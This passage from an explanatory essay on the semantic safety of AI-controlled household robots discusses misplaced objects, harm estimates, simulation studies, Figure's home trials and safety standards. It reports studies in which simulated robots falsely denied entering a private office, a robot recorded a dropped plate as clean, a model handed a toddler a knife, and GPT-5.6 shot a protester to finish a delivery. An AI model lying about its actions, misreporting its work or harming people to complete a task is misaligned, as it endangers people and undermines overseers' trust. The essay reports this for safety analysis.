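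The main drawback of a list of approved places is its rigidity, since a new utensil pot on the counter would stop the robot until someone added the pot to the list. The right list also depends on the object and the request. An oven, for example, is the correct place for a tray of potatoes. With 50 kinds of object and 20 places, someone would have to approve or forbid 1,000 combinations. A household could reduce the work by writing short lists only for the places where a mistake would be serious.

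Lists also don't fix poor physical control. Yu and Qiu found that π0.5 had the lowest rate of semantic failures among the four policies on their tabletop arm, but its rate of execution failures was still fairly high. Even with a perfect list of containers, such a robot would still need a monitor to detect dropped spoons.

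## Harm from plausible errors in simulation and in use

If a robot puts a plastic spatula in the cupboard with the plates, its owner loses a few minutes looking for it. A spatula left in the oven may melt or catch fire the next time someone turns the oven on. The second error is more dangerous, but the two are about equally easy to explain, because a cupboard and an oven are both containers.

The chance of harm from a misplaced object is roughly a product of three probabilities:

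P(harm) = P(error) × P(missed | error) × P(hazard | missed)

Suppose a robot puts a plastic spatula in the oven in 1 of every 100 tidy-ups, people miss the error 42% of the time, as the thermos group did, and half of those who miss it turn on the oven without looking inside. The chance of harm is then 0.01 × 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.0021, or about two heated spatulas per 1,000 tidy-ups. If the robot puts the spatula in the cupboard instead, the chance of a hazard is close to zero, and so is the chance of harm. How sensible an error looks affects whether people prevent or notice it, but not how heat affects the spatula once the oven is on.

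Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what objects and situations mean, rather than harm from collisions. A robot needs it to keep soft toys off a hot stove, or peanuts away from someone with an allergy. Ordinary protections, such as collision avoidance and limits on speed or force, do little to prevent such harm. A robot could gently lower a spatula into a cold oven without triggering any of them.

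The harm may also come long after the error. Most monitors stop when the rollout ends, while the oven is still cold. Erratic failures, however, can cause harm immediately, since a jerking arm can hit someone who notices it but doesn't have time to move away. Limits on speed and force help against that kind of harm.

### The same situations in text and in simulation

A model that has learned a safety rule can still break it when it has to interpret its surroundings itself. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and while the models controlled a simulated robot. The study came out of the fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

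In the written versions, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and became much less safe. Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, even though it knew or suspected that it had.

The knife case is an example of failing to understand the surroundings. A robot has to establish from its cameras that the child is a toddler and the object is a knife, facts that can simply be stated in a written hypothetical. If it misjudges either, knowing the rule about toddlers and knives doesn't help. Fetching something for a person is also an orderly action, so the movements alone might not concern an observer until the knife was in view.

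The robot may have entered the office because it misread the scene, but its denial is a different kind of failure because it contradicted what the robot knew or suspected. Better vision could prevent some of the entries, but it would not make the robot's account honest. The figure of 62 also combines denials by a model that knew it had entered the office with less dishonest denials by one that only suspected it.

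The robot that recorded a dropped plate as clean also made a false statement, but Levine doesn't establish that the model had information to the contrary. In both cases, a supervisor could catch the false statement with a check that doesn't rely on the robot's own account. A log of the robot's position would expose a false denial about the office, and a camera over the sink would expose the unwashed plate.

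Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that their results are not real-world rates, because they designed the experiments to bring out failures. The results don't show, for example, that Haiku 5.5 would hand a toddler a knife three times in ten in a real home. The contrast between text and simulation is more informative because both used the same situations. It means that a developer who tests a model only in writing could substantially overestimate how safe it will be in a robot.

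The models were also general-purpose ones rather than VLAs such as π0.5, although developers increasingly use general-purpose models to control robots. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from researchers at Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, who argue that efforts to align AI with human values fall dangerously short in robotic systems.

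### The wrong way out of a fire

Some models have made dangerous choices even when given a written description of the scene. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) described a fire in text to five language models and asked them to choose one of four directions. In the easy version, every model chose the exit in all 100 runs. The hard version added important thesis materials elsewhere in the building as a distraction.

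| Model | Chose the exit in the hard version |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% |
| Llama-3-8b | 46% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash directed people to the documents in 32% of runs and to a server room in 1%. The prompt had called the documents important, which explains why the model chose them. Following that advice in a burning building could be fatal.

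The errors were also consistent. If two independent runs both went wrong, the chance that they made the same choice would be (32/33)² + (1/33)², or 94%. Repeating the run would still help more here than it did with robot A in the earlier example, because the exit was the most common answer. A majority vote among three runs would choose the exit about 75% of the time. All three would agree on a wrong direction only about 3% of the time, so a robot that stopped whenever its answers differed would rarely lead anyone to the documents. But it would stop about two-thirds of the time, which is a serious drawback in a fire.

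No robot took part in this test, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so it is poor evidence of what current robots would do. It does count against the assumption that dangerous errors disappear as models improve, because Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than its predecessor. But on some map-reading tasks, Han and colleagues found that the newer model succeeded in most runs and the older one in none. Evidently, a model can get better at finding a route without getting better at choosing where to go.

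### Harmful orders and harmless ones

Tests of robot safety often measure whether a model obeys a harmful order, rather than the harm from its plausible errors. RoboHarm, which Robocurve published in September 2026, tested whether three AI models controlling real two-armed robots would carry out five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials. One model refused one task in all 20 trials, and there were two refusals in the other 280.

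These are poor results, but a perfect score would not have prevented the oven error. "Put away the utensils" is a harmless request that a robot has no reason to refuse, and the danger appears only when the robot chooses where to put them. A test of semantic safety has to include requests like this one and score where the robot puts things and what could happen to them there.

Robots can also cause harm by choosing to do something that they were not told to do and that is not a mistake. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put language models in control of a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. In one scene, a protester blocked the entrance to a warehouse. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and carried on with the delivery. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

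As with the stuck drawer, the usual way of doing the task is blocked and the robot finds another. But while putting the utensils in the oven left them in the wrong place, the shooting removed an obstacle to the delivery, so a score for completed deliveries could count that run as a success. Developers who look for harm only among failed rollouts would then miss the shooting.

Tests in simulation can include accidents that nobody would stage in a home. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, plus a bonus task involving a fragile dishwasher. A similar benchmark could include an oven that somebody turns on an hour after the robot has finished.

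### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, the Californian company Figure published results from tests in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Humanoid robots running its Helix 2.5 model tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They had learned these tasks elsewhere, and Figure had collected no data in the 30 homes. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

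According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to finish the whole task, with no partial credit, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. The table lists the criteria and gives an invented example of a sensible error for each task.

| Task | What counted as success | A sensible error that would score zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys put away | One toy goes in the waste-paper basket |
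| Folding towels | Towel fully folded and in the basket | The folded towel goes on a chair |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet corners in the top third of the bed, with the bedding flat | The pillows lie neatly at the foot of the bed |

A robot that fell over in the doorway would also score zero, so the 183 failures could be mostly dropped toys, toys in the wrong container, or something else. Neither 腾讯科技 nor *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) breaks the failures down by type or reports how many involved a safety intervention. The number of safety interventions would be more useful for judging danger than the success rate is.

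The strict criteria probably understate how well the robot handled each step. If it tidied living rooms at the average rate of 56%, and each of 14 toys carried the same independent risk of error, it would have handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time, since 0.96 to the power of 14 is about 0.56. That is a respectable rate for tidying, but the robot's safety depends on what happened to the other 4% of toys.

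The tasks also offered few chances to make a dangerous mistake, because the robot didn't have to handle anything hot, sharp or poisonous. Putting a toy in the wrong basket or folding a towel badly is at most a nuisance. The trial was a good way to find out whether robots can work in unfamiliar homes, but it revealed little about semantic safety. A company could reach 90% on these tasks and still know little about whether its robot would use a spatula and an oven safely.

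Figure reported a behaviour relevant to Levine's hope that robots will repair their own errors. When a grasp or fold went wrong, the robot sometimes stepped back, changed its stance or walked round to the other side of the bed to continue. In these cases it was correcting physical errors in a task it was still doing. To take a misplaced spatula out of the oven, it would have to recognise that a step it had completed was the wrong one.

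For each failure, a more useful report would list the request, where each object ended up, whether a person intervened, and who noticed the error and when. Two annotators could do this for all 183 failures in a few days. They could also mark errors that would have been dangerous with a different object, so that a toy in a switched-off oven would count as a warning even though it did no damage.

### Barriers and remote supervisors

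Robots at work today avoid dangerous errors mostly because they have few opportunities to make them. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, but mostly in limited settings. Figure's previous humanoid, for example, spent about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina in 2025, moving more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding. Salvador notes that BMW's account of the pilot also describes extra safety barriers and partitions.

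A factory robot handles a limited range of parts behind a barrier, so it can make few kinds of substitution. Putting a panel in the wrong fixture may stop production, but it is unlikely to harm someone later, as an object left in an oven could. The record of 90,000 parts is therefore good evidence of endurance but weak evidence about robots in kitchens, where objects vary and no barrier separates people from the robot.

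In homes, some companies plan to use human supervision instead. The robotics company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a home humanoid with basic autonomy, and lets owners schedule remote experts for unfamiliar or complicated tasks. This should help with tasks that an owner expects to be difficult, but the owner would have little reason to schedule an expert for putting away utensils, which becomes difficult only if something unexpected happens, such as the drawer sticking.

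The remote expert also sees only what the robot's cameras show. An expert who joins after the robot has closed the oven door would see a clear counter, just as the owner would.

### What a safety standard asks for

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots, predates VLAs. It requires designers to ensure that a robot's incorrect autonomous decisions don't create an unacceptable risk of harm. They can do this by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the effects of a wrong one.

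This requirement focuses on consequences, so it covers a sensible error as fully as an erratic one. A designer can't excuse a robot for using the oven by saying that a child might have done the same. But the requirement is hard to apply to a learned policy, because the designer has to know which wrong decisions are possible before judging their risk. An engineer can look for them in the branches of a conventional robot's program, but π0.5 has no such branches, so its developers would have to rely on tests and their own imagination.

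General machinery standards also call for designers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means predictable human behaviour that the designer did not intend. Turning on an oven without looking inside is predictable, but it is hardly misuse of the robot, since the person may not have touched the robot. A risk assessment for a household robot should treat such actions as normal behaviour and identify where the robot could leave something that would make them dangerous.

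An emergency stop, the standard remedy on a factory floor, does little against this kind of harm because someone has to recognise the error before pressing the button. Cutting the power can also make a standing humanoid fall.

### Learning in use, or restricting first

Levine's approach, as described on The Peterman Pod, is to put robots into the world, watch what happens and adjust. The case for this is strongest with rare errors, which small trials are unlikely to reveal. If a robot makes a dangerous substitution once in 10,000 tasks, a 420-attempt trial like Figure's would have a 4% chance of including at least one. Developers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance.

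If a thousand homes each gave their robot ten tasks a day, the robots would reach 30,000 tasks in three days. Developers could then retrain the policy, and the correction would reach every robot. Nobody could list in advance all the kitchens, drawers and habits in those homes, so some errors may be impossible to find without using the robots there.

The same figures are also an argument against it. In those three days the robots would make about three dangerous substitutions, each in somebody's home, and the developers would learn only of the ones that people noticed. At the thermos rate, the chance that anyone had noticed one by the third day would fall from 95% to about 82%, a modest delay. How people notice matters more, because the first sign of a spatula in an oven may be the smell of burning plastic.

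Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, argue that people must be able to predict a robot's behaviour before they can use it. They note that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time would still make 100 errors a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. Popular AI draws the stricter conclusion from RoboHarm that a model's own refusals are a weak barrier and the machine itself needs limits.

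Figure's results weaken the claim that robots have to learn in customers' homes. Its model succeeded in 56% of trials when pretrained on Index, the company's dataset of human behaviour, and in 9% without that pretraining, with the task data and other training conditions held constant. The improvement came from training done before the robots entered any of the 30 homes. However, recordings of people may be less useful for errors that only robots make, because few people film themselves correcting such errors, for example by taking cutlery out of the oven.

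Waiting would also sacrifice little paid work for now, since Anthropic estimates that robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. A developer that kept its robots away from ovens for another year would also lose data, however, and for a company like Physical Intelligence that may be the greater loss.

Learning during use could also spread errors. In Artificial Analysis' benchmark, each model practises a task five times, then works in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it wrote during practice. If a model noted that the oven is a good place for utensils when the drawer sticks, it would take that advice into every later kitchen. Someone should read such notes before the robot uses them, which is easier than inspecting a neural network's weights.

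The two approaches conflict less if developers restrict robots according to how much harm an error could do, and let them make minor mistakes. A robot could tidy toys and towels in thousands of homes while a lock keeps it from opening the oven. If it pulls at the locked door with a spatula in its gripper, a sensor in the lock could record the attempt. The developer would then learn almost as much as if the robot had put the spatula in the oven, without damaging the spatula.

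Locks protect only against dangers that somebody thought of. A household would probably think of the oven, but is less likely to guard against a robot that refills an empty water bottle with clear cleaning fluid or stores a child's medicine in the biscuit tin. Developers can cover more of these cases by restricting whole classes of object, such as medicines, blades and chemicals, until the robot has a long record with harmless objects. The robot must still recognise a medicine to leave it alone. The knife in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations is a reason to test that ability with cameras as well as in text.
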